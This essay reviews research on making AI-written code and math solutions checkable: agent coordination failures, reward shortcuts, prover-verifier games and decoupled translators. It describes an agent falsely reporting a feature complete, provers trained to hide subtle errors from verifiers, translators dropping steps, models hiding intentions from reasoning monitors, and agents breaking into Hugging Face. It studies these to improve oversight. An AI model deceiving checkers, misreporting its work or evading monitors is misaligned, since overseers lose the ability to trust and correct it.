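Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts. In 42%, one agent had explained its plan but the other did not account for that work. In 32%, an agent broke a commitment. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported the feature complete, but the check was missing from the merged code. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as unanswered questions. The pairs that succeeded tended to make specific agreements, such as which lines each agent would edit.

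The researchers invite others to train agents on these tasks but did not do so themselves. The tests already provide an automatic reward, but it would have a shortcut. Agents may divide the work however they like as long as the merged code contains both features, so one agent could send its instructions to the other and do nothing else. If that worked as well as one agent working alone, GPT-5's score would rise from 28% to 48% without the model getting any better at combining work. A training environment could block this by requiring a substantial contribution from each agent.

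Even without the shortcut, training on this reward would not teach agents to write maintainable code, because two agents can get full marks by agreeing to stay in separate files and duplicating the code they both need. The merged program would pass, but a later author would have to maintain both copies.

### Whether the next author is a person or an agent

In all these experiments, agents extended or combined the code. That is the right test if agents will maintain the code in practice. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a software product at OpenAI written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent. The project grew to about a million lines in five months. Engineers decide what to build and check the results, but agents do most of the code review. The team accepts code that doesn't match people's style preferences, as long as it is "correct, maintainable, and legible to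 future agent runs".

*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further, arguing that coding agents can replace human review altogether. It cites the rise in SWE-bench results from under 2% to over 70% in about two years as evidence of what agents can do. That rise is poor evidence that the code no longer needs a reviewer, because the results come from tests, and METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed the same kind of tests.

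Lopopolo's experience supports the case for agent maintainers better, though it comes from one team with no comparison group. His team still needed orderly code even though agents wrote and maintained everything. Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the codebase, including bad ones, and at first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They later wrote their standards into automatic checks and had agents make regular repairs. The checks limit file size, enforce naming conventions and control which parts of the program may depend on which others. A separate rule favours shared code over duplicates. A human team could use nearly all of these rules. Lopopolo adds that nobody yet knows whether such a codebase will stay coherent over years.

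*Harness Engineering*, a commentary on his post of the same title, argues that developers should direct human input to where it matters most instead of trying to eliminate it. People who step in only for difficult decisions still need to understand the code.

In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) tested what agents gain from code that people would call clean. They made six pairs of codebases that behaved the same but differed in how many problems SonarQube, a static analyser, reported. For three pairs, agents made clean code messier, for example by duplicating logic and merging helper functions into the code that used them. For the other three, agents cleaned up messy code. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, without being told which version it had, for a total of 660 attempts.

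| Measure | Cleaner code compared with messier code |
|---|---|
| Average share of hidden tests passed | 91.3% against 92.1% |
| Input tokens (text the model read) | 7.1% fewer |
| Output tokens (text the model wrote) | 8.5% fewer |
| Returns to files it had already edited | 33.8% fewer |

With cleaner code, the agent used slightly fewer tokens but was no more successful. It read 10.7% fewer tokens on tasks that involved several parts of a program, but 1.8% more on tasks centred on one very complicated function or class. In one project, the cleanup replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short, named helpers. This let the agent search for the right place to edit, and it read 35% fewer tokens. In another project, the cleanup added helpers around complicated logic but left the logic itself unchanged, and the agent read 8% more tokens.

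Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which makes the analyser used to define "clean" in the experiment, and they chose the projects and wrote the tasks. They tested one model in one coding tool, and token use varied widely between attempts at the same task. The results are modest evidence that people and agents benefit from some of the same qualities in code. They do not support the view that code can suit agents without those qualities, at least if the developer cares about cost.

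They also reveal a weakness in the reward in the worked example. If a capable agent does equally well with clean and messy code, a reward based on its success rate gives a model no reason to write clean code. A developer could use a weaker next author, limit its tokens, or subtract a small penalty for each token it uses. Any of these changes could make the extra effort of working with messy code affect the reward, even when the final tests pass.

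Changing the agent or its budget still wouldn't show whether people can extend the code. CodeThread doesn't test people building on an agent's work, because Patel and colleagues would have had to recruit many developers and account for how well each one knew the project. An agent can search a million lines in seconds and may cope with long, repetitive files that would exhaust a person. But a person who knows the project may notice at once that an agent has dropped an error check. Until someone compares how well people and agents extend the same code, a developer who trains a model on agents' follow-on success can claim only that its code is easier for agents to extend.

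## Training solutions that a weaker reader can check

People are also too slow and expensive to check every solution in a training run, so a prover-verifier game uses a small language model, the verifier, in their place. The verifier learns to judge whether solutions are correct. A larger model, the prover, earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. If a weak model can check a solution, perhaps a busy person can too. Kirchner and colleagues trained models this way and then tested that idea on people.

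### The original game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. The idea comes from interactive proofs, a part of complexity theory in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited but trustworthy verifier. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover for getting the verifier to answer "yes", whether or not that is correct. The prover therefore has an incentive to help the verifier when the correct answer is "yes" and to deceive it when the correct answer is "no".

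In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares contained a blue plus sign. It could process only part of the grid, so it relied on the prover for a location to check. After training, the prover sent the location of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise, it sent the location of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier examined the patch and answered "no".

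A checking procedure is complete if some prover can always convince the verifier when the answer is "yes". It is sound if no prover can convince the verifier when the answer is "no". A verifier that accepts everything is complete but not sound, and one that rejects everything is sound but not complete.

Whether the game leads to a complete and sound procedure depends on who commits to a strategy first. The prover's loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". Suppose that half the answers are "yes", that the verifier can't solve the problems alone, and that the prover commits first:

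- If the prover's messages carry no information, the verifier can do no better than 50% every time, and the prover's loss is −ln(0.5) ≈ 0.69.
- If the messages let the verifier give "yes" a probability of 90% when it is true and 10% when it is false, the prover's average loss is (0.11 + 2.30) / 2 ≈ 1.20.

The prover does better by revealing nothing. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic.

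If the verifier commits first, it can adopt a rule such as "look where the prover points, and answer 'yes' only if there is a blue plus". The prover's best response is then to give real evidence whenever it exists. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the first player chooses well, knowing that the second will respond as well as it can. Anil and colleagues proved that, with the verifier first, these equilibria are exactly the complete and sound procedures. The verifier must also commit before it sees the problem. Otherwise it could settle on the right answer to that problem without learning to check anything.

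Such an equilibrium takes a lot of computation to find, so the researchers updated the two networks in turn, which is closer to both players choosing at once. In that version, the verifier can get stuck ignoring the prover, because neither player gains by changing alone. High accuracy during training can also be misleading, because the verifier may have learned a "tell", an irrelevant feature of the messages that happens to go with the right answer.

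The researchers therefore froze the trained verifier and attacked it in two ways, by training the prover further and by optimising the messages directly. On the blue-plus task, the verifier still accepted all the true claims. It rejected every false claim from the retrained prover and 99% of those backed by optimised messages. (The paper's tables call this rejection rate precision, but the numbers fit only specificity, the term used in the captions.) For comparison, they trained another verifier alongside a prover whose objective was always the right answer. This second verifier rejected none of the false claims, because its training had never required it to reject a message.

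### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to written solutions of grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. Their verifier reads a problem and a proposed solution, and estimates whether the solution is correct. The prover is a single language model that plays either a helpful or a sneaky role, depending on its prompt. It earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect ones in the sneaky role. The sneaky prompt is a request for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, presented as a study aid.

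Write c(x, z) = 1 if solution z gives the right answer to problem x, and 0 otherwise. Write v(x, z) for the verifier's verdict, a number from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). Checkability then has two parts:

- Completeness: for every problem, the helpful prover's solution has c = 1 and v = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem and every prover from the same model family, if the solution has c = 0, then v = 0.

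Because the definition is restricted to one model family, a verifier that is sound against today's prover may still accept errors from a larger model or one trained differently. No real verifier meets even this restricted definition, so the researchers settled for a helpful prover that is usually right and a verifier that usually accepts its correct solutions and rarely accepts the wrong solutions that can be found with a limited amount of training.

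Let h(x) and s(x) be the helpful and sneaky solutions to problem x, and let E stand for the average over problems. The verifier's reward is

R_V = −½ E[l(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] − ½ E[l(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x)))],

where l is a loss that is 0 when the verdict matches the truth and positive otherwise. The prover's reward is

R_P = ½ E[r(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − c(x, s(x)))].

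The second input to r, written q, is 1 if the solution suits the prover's role, meaning that it is correct for the helpful prover or incorrect for the sneaky one. The function r must meet two conditions:

1. r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any v₁ and v₂. A solution that suits the role always earns more than one that doesn't, however convincing the other is.
2. r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂. Among solutions that suit the role, the more convincing one earns more.

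A simple function that satisfies both is r = v + 2q, which gives a reward between 2 and 3 to solutions that suit the role and between 0 and 1 to the rest.

### What the equilibrium theorem needs

Kirchner and colleagues' main theorem is that, with these rewards and the verifier committing first, a Stackelberg equilibrium is equivalent to completeness and soundness. To see why, suppose the helpful prover got one problem wrong at an equilibrium. By the first condition, it would gain by switching to a correct solution, so this can't be an equilibrium. Now suppose the verifier gave some incorrect solution a score above 0. The sneaky prover would gain by switching to that solution, which would make the verifier err. But the verifier makes no errors at an equilibrium, so this can't be an equilibrium either.

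The last step assumes a perfect verifier, and a verifier much smaller than the prover is unlikely to be perfect. The theorem also assumes that the prover can be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem, but real models can't solve every problem, and they sample their words at random. Finally, it assumes that the prover always finds its best response, but training a neural network finds at best a strategy that small changes don't improve. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that real models and training don't meet the last two assumptions, and they use the theorem as a guide to designing the game.

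The 2021 theorem also depends on its restrictions on the players' strategies. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) relaxed these restrictions in *Neural Interactive Proofs* and constructed a case in which reaching an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid procedure.

### One round of training

The training problems came from GSM, a collection of grade-school word problems, and from 100,000 similar problems that the researchers generated with ChatGPT. They used half for the prover and half for the verifier. A round proceeds as follows:

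1. The researchers collect solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
2. They train a verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem, using the Bradley–Terry method that developers also use for preference scores.
3. They train the prover by reinforcement learning, choosing the helpful or sneaky role at random for each problem.
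4. They stop when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones.
5. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round.

Both models restart from their original weights each round, so only the data carries over. A trick that fooled the verifier in one round appears in the verifier's training data in the next, so the sneaky prover has to learn a different one.

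In practice, the verifier's scores can be any number, positive or negative. The most successful prover reward, signed relative convincingness, compares each solution's score with the average for solutions that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. A solution at or below the average gets −1, whether or not it is correct. A solution above the average gets the difference as its reward if it suits the role, and the negative of the difference if it doesn't. An alternative, correctness-gated convincingness, gives the verifier's raw score if the solution suits the role and −2 otherwise.

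Suppose that the helpful prover writes four solutions to one problem, with made-up verifier scores that average 0.5:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Signed reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Wrong but convincing | 1.4 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −2.0 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −0.8 | −1.3 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −0.6 | −1.1 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

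Under the signed reward, the correct but unconvincing solution earns slightly less than the wrong but convincing one. The researchers deliberately broke the theorem's first condition in this way so that convincing the verifier would take priority over being right. If the sneaky prover had written the same four solutions, the signed rewards would be −1.5, 0.9, −1 and −1, so only the wrong but convincing one would earn a positive reward.

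The gated reward is closer to the theory but worked worse. The sneaky prover quickly learned to be wrong but was slow to become convincing. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles drifted into different styles, which gave the verifier a cue like the one in the 2021 game. With the gated reward, a very small classifier could tell the helpful and sneaky solutions apart throughout training. With the signed reward, it could do so easily in the first round but was close to guessing by the last. The researchers say they may not have found the best settings for the gated reward.

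### How large the verifier should be

The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, and the researchers measured their sizes by the computing power used to train them. The game worked when the verifier was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote rambling, repetitive text. In one example, its answer to a question about a father's age began with a string of sentences about defining useful concepts and ended by calculating a dollar amount.

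When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not get better at resisting deception over the rounds. The researchers suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. But they tuned the method for only one size, so poor settings could explain some of these failures.

To measure soundness, the researchers trained separate provers only to fool the verifier from a given round. These attacks generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, none of the three kinds of attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps in any round after the first. When it had a thousandth, two of them kept succeeding until the fifth and last round. The result is encouraging, but it covers only attacks of this kind and length.

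### The test on people

In the main study, 75 contractors judged whether solutions to GSM test problems were correct. They had 45 seconds per solution, could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and had to guess if time ran out. No one told them whether their judgments were right, and each person worked for at most four hours, to limit practice and fatigue. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments and removed four people who did no better than chance.

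The researchers wanted both a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, so they left out problems that the model solved on all 128 attempts or on none. This removed about a third of the problems for each round. The results therefore cover problems of middling difficulty for the model, where a reader's check is most useful.

For the first comparison, the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, often worked the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People became slower at judging them and, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from a less heavily trained model. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve.

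Some of these errors may come from a mismatch in grading criteria rather than from misreading. The automatic grader checks only the final answer, but the contractors had instructions to judge whether the whole solution was valid. A contractor who rejected a garbled derivation with the right final answer may have followed the instructions and still been marked wrong.

Over the rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and needed less time to label them correctly. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and it solved considerably more problems. However, it gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone. The paper plots the human judges' accuracy but doesn't state the percentages.

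The game therefore preserved legibility as the model improved, but did not make solutions easier to judge than they were at the start. The starting model already wrote readable solutions because the researchers had lightly trained it on mathematics that included proofs and derivations by people. They acknowledge that they could have stopped the correctness-only training early and kept a less accurate but more legible model. Without a comparison of equally accurate models, it is hard to know how much of the helpful prover's advantage came from the game and how much came from the model changing less during training.

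The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot with ten people, who had a minute for each solution. Their accuracy was fairly high in the first rounds and fell in the later ones, which is consistent with the flaws becoming harder to see. But everyone saw the rounds in order, over about a month, so fatigue or boredom could also explain the decline. If practice improved their judgment instead, the true effect would be larger than measured. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed.

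In one late sneaky solution, two flatmates want to paint 1,150 square feet and share the cost. A gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution adds up the areas correctly, explains why the number of gallons must be rounded up, and splits the bill evenly. But it gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75. Someone without a calculator could easily miss this in 45 seconds. Another sneaky solution from the same round had a less subtle flaw, treating November as 11 days long.

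GPT-4's ratings of short portions of these solutions support the general trend. During training, the average portion of a wrong solution became more valid while the worst portion stayed clearly invalid, because the sneaky prover was learning to confine its error to one place.

### Whether a small model can stand in for a person

The main study is evidence that training against a small model can help people, a result that surprised the researchers. A plausible explanation is that a small model and a hurried person both struggle with long, disorderly text, so both benefit from a solution that states each quantity and takes one step at a time. But they can miss different errors. A person may skim a familiar-looking sum that a model recalculates, and a small model may overlook an absurdity that any adult would notice.

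Another experiment by Kirchner and colleagues suggests that training with a verifier doesn't always help people. They dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for its verifier score. Over repeated rounds, the verifier generally became harder to fool, but people's accuracy on the prover's solutions did not change significantly. This result comes from the same pilot, so it isn't conclusive, but it is a reason to test directly whether people can check the solutions rather than treat a stronger verifier as proof that they are more legible.

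The main study also tested a narrow set of conditions. The problems all came from one dataset, with standard solutions a few lines long, and the judges were contractors with 45 seconds each rather than experts with ample time. A specialist reviewing a proof might prefer a shorter argument that skips routine steps, even though a small verifier might need all of them.

Newer models have played similar games on harder questions, but without training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) used 198 runs on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The experiment gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right answer and told it to argue for a wrong one in up to 12 rounds of discussion. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not told of the deception, accepted the wrong answer in 12 runs (6.1%). When the prompt also told Sonnet that its opponent was a smaller model and that it should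 keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 runs (9.1%).

These rates are low for an untrained verifier, but they measure only what two prompts can achieve. The paper warns that they do not cover every prover that adapts. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover had thousands of training steps to search for the verifier's blind spots, and it found them in early verifiers.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) also uses weaker models as readers, but tests whether they can use a stronger model's reasoning. A weaker model sees the reasoning up to a cutoff point and tries to answer the question. Its average accuracy across different cutoffs is one of the measures of legibility. The weaker model should score lower if the stronger one skips essential steps. However, the measure uses only reasoning that led to a correct answer, so it can show that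 good reasoning is easy to follow, but not that a reader would notice bad reasoning, as soundness requires.

The game also depends on known answers. Without them, the researchers couldn't label wrong solutions for the verifier or decide which role a solution suited. The game therefore can't be used to train a model directly on many of the problems where people most need help with checking, because no one knows the answers yet. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on problems with known answers would stay legible on others, but they did not test this.

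### A by-product that is good at hiding errors

Every round of the game also trains a sneaky prover to make mistakes that are hard to find. In Kirchner and colleagues' main experiments, the sneaky and helpful provers have the same weights and differ only in their prompts. Releasing the helpful prover would therefore also release the sneaky one, and a suitable prompt might be enough to make the released model write such mistakes. Hammond and Adam-Day warn more generally that such games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one at least part of the time, and that the skill might work on people.

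A developer could give the sneaky role to a separate model and keep that model private. This is feasible, since Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to attack the verifier, but they did not report whether a helpful prover trained without shared weights would be as legible. Sharing weights may help the game if it keeps the two roles' styles similar, so that the verifier cannot easily use style to tell them apart. But the researchers suspect that sharing lowers the helpful prover's accuracy towards the end of each round.

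The sneaky model can supply realistic errors for training critics, which are models that look for mistakes in other models' work. *SPC* (2025) sets this up as a game, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to replace a correct step in a solution with a wrong one while a critic learns to detect the replacement.

Another model checks that a new step is wrong by repeatedly completing the solution from the original step and from the replacement. The pair enters the game only if the original leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the replacement never does. This guards against counting a harmless rewording as an error. But it leaves out mistakes that the model sometimes recovers from, and those may be the ones a human reader is most likely to overlook.

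### Attempts to extend the idea to code

Kirchner and colleagues use code only as an illustration, describing a sorting program that a very capable model might make efficient but unreadable. The closest follow-up is Hammond and Adam-Day's experiment, in which models discussed whether a program met its description.

The researchers took programming problems from the APPS dataset and chose two human-written solutions to each. GPT-4o-mini inserted a subtle bug into one of them, typically by changing about seven characters, and the researchers confirmed that the altered program failed at least one test. GPT-4o then played the prover and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. The researchers trained both models over eight rounds on conversations in which the verifier had reached the right verdict.

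In most versions of this game, the verifier could ask questions, which Kirchner and colleagues' verifier could not. In theory, that makes the game much more powerful, because the verifier can choose a question that a dishonest prover would struggle to answer. The most accurate versions used either one prover or two provers that couldn't communicate, and they improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone.

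That figure probably overstates the benefit of the conversation. The verifier that was trained alone rejected too many programs from the start, and training made this worse because it kept only conversations with correct verdicts. When the researchers replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the true label, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the conversational versions changed little on average.

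The experiment also did not train a model to write legible code. People had written the programs, and the provers learned only to discuss them. No human readers took part. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) returns to mathematics and has a separate model rewrite the solutions, but it also leaves human evaluation to future work. For both code and newer versions of the game, researchers have largely not tested whether what helps a small verifier also helps a person.

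In a fuller test for code, the helpful prover might patch the Django username bug and briefly explain the fix, while the sneaky prover would write a plausible patch that still accepted some usernames containing a line break. A small verifier would read both, and the project's tests would determine which was correct. After several rounds, programmers would judge new patches under a time limit.

Faulty tests would do more damage here than under an ordinary test reward. If an overly strict test rejected a correct patch, the sneaky prover would earn reward for writing it, and the next verifier would learn to reject it. If a test missed a bug, the helpful prover would earn reward for a convincing but broken patch, and the verifier would learn to accept it. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken suggests that this could happen often. The human study would also need a different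 design from the one for mathematics, because programmers can run code as well as read it, as the students in Wen and colleagues' experiment did.

Other recent work on code strengthens automated checking but gives people a smaller role in it. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) trains one model both to write programs and to check them with tests it writes, using known correct results as a guide. It reports that more programs work on the first attempt, but still warns developers to verify the code independently. Like any reward based on tests, this one gives the model no direct reason to write code that people can follow.

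*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) uses a formal proof checker, a program that confirms mathematically that code meets a written specification. This comes closer to soundness than any small language model could, but only with respect to the specification. If the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list passes. The project's reward therefore includes hidden probes and an audit that can overrule the proof checker. A person who relies on such a proof still has to read the specification and notice that it lacks a requirement for the output to contain the same items as the input.

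## The cost in accuracy, and using a separate model to explain

Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover stayed readable, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be right. The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be checkable as well as correct. Kim and Lee, in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60% and the correctness-only model's at about 80%, a difference of 20 points. Kirchner and colleagues show these results only in charts, without printing the numbers. If the starting model solved about 40% of the problems, Kim and Lee's figures would fit OpenAI's statement that the prover-verifier game achieved half the improvement of correctness-only training.

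Whether the tax is worth paying depends on the reader. Suppose that people misjudge 20% of the checkable prover's solutions and 40% of the correctness-only model's, and that they misjudge right and wrong solutions equally often. The 20% is made up, but the doubling is close to what OpenAI reported for heavily optimised solutions. For 100 problems, the results would be:

| Model | Right answers | Right answers the reader accepts | Wrong answers the reader accepts |
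|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for correctness only | 80 | 48 | 8 |
| Checkable prover | 60 | 48 | 8 |
| As accurate as the former, as clear as the latter | 80 | 64 | 4 |

With these numbers, the clearer writing exactly makes up for the lower accuracy. If readers still misjudged unclear solutions twice as often as clear ones, but misjudged fewer than 20% of the clear ones, they would do better with the correctness-only model. If they misjudged more than 20% of the clear ones, they would do better with the checkable prover. All readers would do better with a model that was as clear as the checkable prover and as accurate as the correctness-only model.

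### Two possible causes

One possible cause of the lower accuracy is that a single reward covers both being correct and convincing the verifier. The game's most successful version prioritized convincing the verifier, so some loss is unsurprising.

The prover also had no separate space to reason before writing its proof. A language model uses the text it has already written as working memory, so the verifier was scoring the same text that the prover used to find its answer. The model trained only for correctness tended to solve a problem in several ways, which may have helped it catch its own mistakes. A prover that drops this repetition to raise its verifier score may lose that benefit.

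Kirchner and colleagues suspected this themselves and warned that their experiment might overstate the tax. They suggested that one model could solve the problem in whatever way worked best and another could turn the result into a readable justification. Kim and Lee built such a system.

### The decoupled game

The decoupled game separates finding the answer from explaining it. Kim and Lee used grade-school mathematics problems and proceeded as follows:

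1. **Train a solver.** A copy of Llama-2-7b-chat learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Its weights then stay fixed.
2. **Collect its solutions.** The solver writes 16 solutions to each of about 16,000 problems. Half of the problems are for training the translator and half for training the verifier.
3. **Train a verifier.** A smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, reads a problem and a rewritten solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. It learns from the translators of every round so far, with each round weighted twice as heavily as the one before.
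4. **Train a translator.** Another copy of Llama-2-7b-chat reads the problem and the solver's solution, then writes its own version. In its faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it sees the true answer and must argue for a different one.
5. **Repeat.** Kim and Lee ran eight rounds, restarting both models each time and ending rounds early by much the same rule as in the ordinary game.

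Giving the sneaky translator the true answer saves it from having to solve the problem just to avoid being right by accident.

For each solution, the translator writes four versions, and Kim and Lee rescale the verifier's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A version's reward is −2 if its answer doesn't suit the role or its score is average or below. Otherwise, the reward is the rescaled score, except that when the solver was wrong, the faithful translator gets the negative of that score, which discourages it from defending the mistake too well.

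Suppose that all four faithful versions keep the solver's answer:

| Rescaled score | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| −0.6 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.0 | −2 | −2 |

The exception does less to discourage convincing wrong answers than it seems. With four versions, a rescaled score can't exceed about 1.7, so an above-average version always loses less than a below-average one, even when the answer is wrong. The translator therefore does best by making a wrong answer slightly more convincing than average, and gains nothing by making the mistake easy to see.

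Kim and Lee also changed the definition of checkability. Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness required the prover to be right every time. In the decoupled game, the verifier only has to accept the translator's solution whenever its answer is correct, so a system can be checkable and still make mistakes.

Their theorem states that, when the verifier commits first, the game is in equilibrium if and only if completeness and soundness hold and the translator always keeps the solver's answer. Like the theorem for the ordinary game, it assumes a perfect verifier is available. It also uses a reward that makes no exception for cases where the solver is wrong, so in the theory the faithful translator benefits from defending the solver's mistakes.

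### What happened to the tax

Kim and Lee tested the models on 1,024 new problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Prover from the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss in accuracy almost disappeared. However, its prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so the translator could preserve accuracy just by copying the answer. It is harder to tell whether its explanations helped anyone check it.

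Kim and Lee did not run a test with people. They observed that the faithful translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds. The sneaky translator also needed more training steps to find convincing errors in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool. Neither observation shows that people could check the solutions more accurately. Accurate checking matters because the solver got 43% of the test problems wrong, and the translator would normally have written an explanation for each wrong answer.

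The legibility tax is probably smaller than the ordinary game's 22.3% suggests. The prover in that game improved on the starting model only about a quarter as much as the solver did, compared with half as much in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment. Kim and Lee used much weaker models, different prompts and a different training algorithm, and they gave the sneaky prover the true answer. They also stopped the ordinary game at its fourth round because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one.

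The comparison can't show which of the two suspected causes matters more, because the decoupled game addresses both. It removes correctness from the translator's task and lets the solver work freely before anyone writes the proof. Letting the ordinary prover reason privately before writing its proof, with the reward unchanged, would help separate the causes. Kim and Lee propose this test as future work. If the change recovered most of the lost accuracy, a developer might not need a separate translator.

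The models were also small and old. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and results from a solver that fails on 43% of grade-school problems are weak evidence about current systems. The choice of verifier may matter too, since a preliminary trial with a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier produced only limited improvements in legibility. Using a translator also takes more computation, because a second model must write a second text for every answer.

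### An explanation that leaves out a step

In one of Kim and Lee's sample problems, people borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126, then adds 42 to get 168. The untrained translator's version is wordy but includes the addition. After eight rounds, the faithful translator's version lists 42 for yesterday and calculates 126 for today, then gives the answer as 168 without adding the two numbers.

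The sneaky translator's final version has the same two steps but gives 126 as the answer. Every calculation in both versions is correct, so a reader who checks only the written steps can't tell which answer is right. They have to notice that the question asks for a total and do the missing addition themselves. That is easy here, but a missing step in a harder problem might be the one that most needs checking.

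This example shows that a shorter solution can be less useful to a reader, and that training can override instructions. The faithful translator's prompt told it to follow the solver's reasoning exactly and explain every step, but its reward depended only on the final answer and the verifier's score. A single example doesn't show how often the translator leaves out a step.

### When the explanation must match the reasoning

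Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it gives the solver's answer. In research on explanations, "faithful" usually has the stronger meaning that an explanation reflects how the model actually reached its answer. The decoupled game doesn't reward this stronger kind of faithfulness. If the verifier scores a different argument for the same answer higher, the translator gets a higher reward for writing that argument.

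An explanation that doesn't match how the solver found its answer is often harmless when the goal is to check the result. Suppose a solver repairs the Django username validators by copying `\Z` from a published patch, and a translator explains the repair by describing how `$` and `\Z` treat a final line break. A maintainer could confirm the explanation without knowing that the solver copied the fix.

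The substitution is more serious when the solver is wrong. The solver's working may contain an obvious slip, such as adding the wrong two numbers. A translator that has to justify the same answer might replace the slip with a smoother argument, hiding the easiest clue to the error. An invented explanation can also mislead when the reader can check only part of it. If an agent chose a software library because it made the tests pass, a translator might justify the choice by saying that the library is well maintained. This could be true, but the reader would not learn that maintenance played no part in the choice.

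The translator's argument is written to convince a verifier, so it cannot replace the solver's reasoning for auditing a model's motives. The tidy explanation of `\Z` would hide the fact that the solver had looked up the answer, which is what the Qwen Team's monitor was meant to catch. Investigators also relied on the original reasoning after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, led one of the investigations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo "piensa" la IA* (2026), he wrote that the work would have been much harder without transcripts of the agents' reasoning.

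Applying the decoupled game to programs would raise a further problem, because a program has no single final answer to preserve. If a translator rewrote a tangled patch as a clean one, the closest check would be whether it passed the same tests, but it could still behave differently in cases the tests don't cover. It would be safer to leave the patch unchanged and have the translator write only the explanation, though the code itself would be no easier to read or extend.

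### Rewarding the reasoning or only the output

Many current models write a private chain of thought before the reply that the user sees, so a developer who wants legible work can reward readable reasoning or a readable final output. In Kirchner and colleagues' game these are the same, because the prover's reasoning is its output. In the decoupled game, the verifier scores only the translator's text, so the solver isn't rewarded for making its reasoning look convincing.

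Safety is another reason to leave the reasoning out of the reward. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that reasoning may contain information that training penalises a model for showing in its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave, which an automated monitor can look for. But if a grader also penalises such intentions in the reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by no longer writing down what it intends, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. Kirchner and colleagues give a similar warning when they argue for using a translator. Rewarding tidy reasoning puts milder pressure on the model than penalising bad intentions, but it still teaches the model to write its reasoning for a grader.

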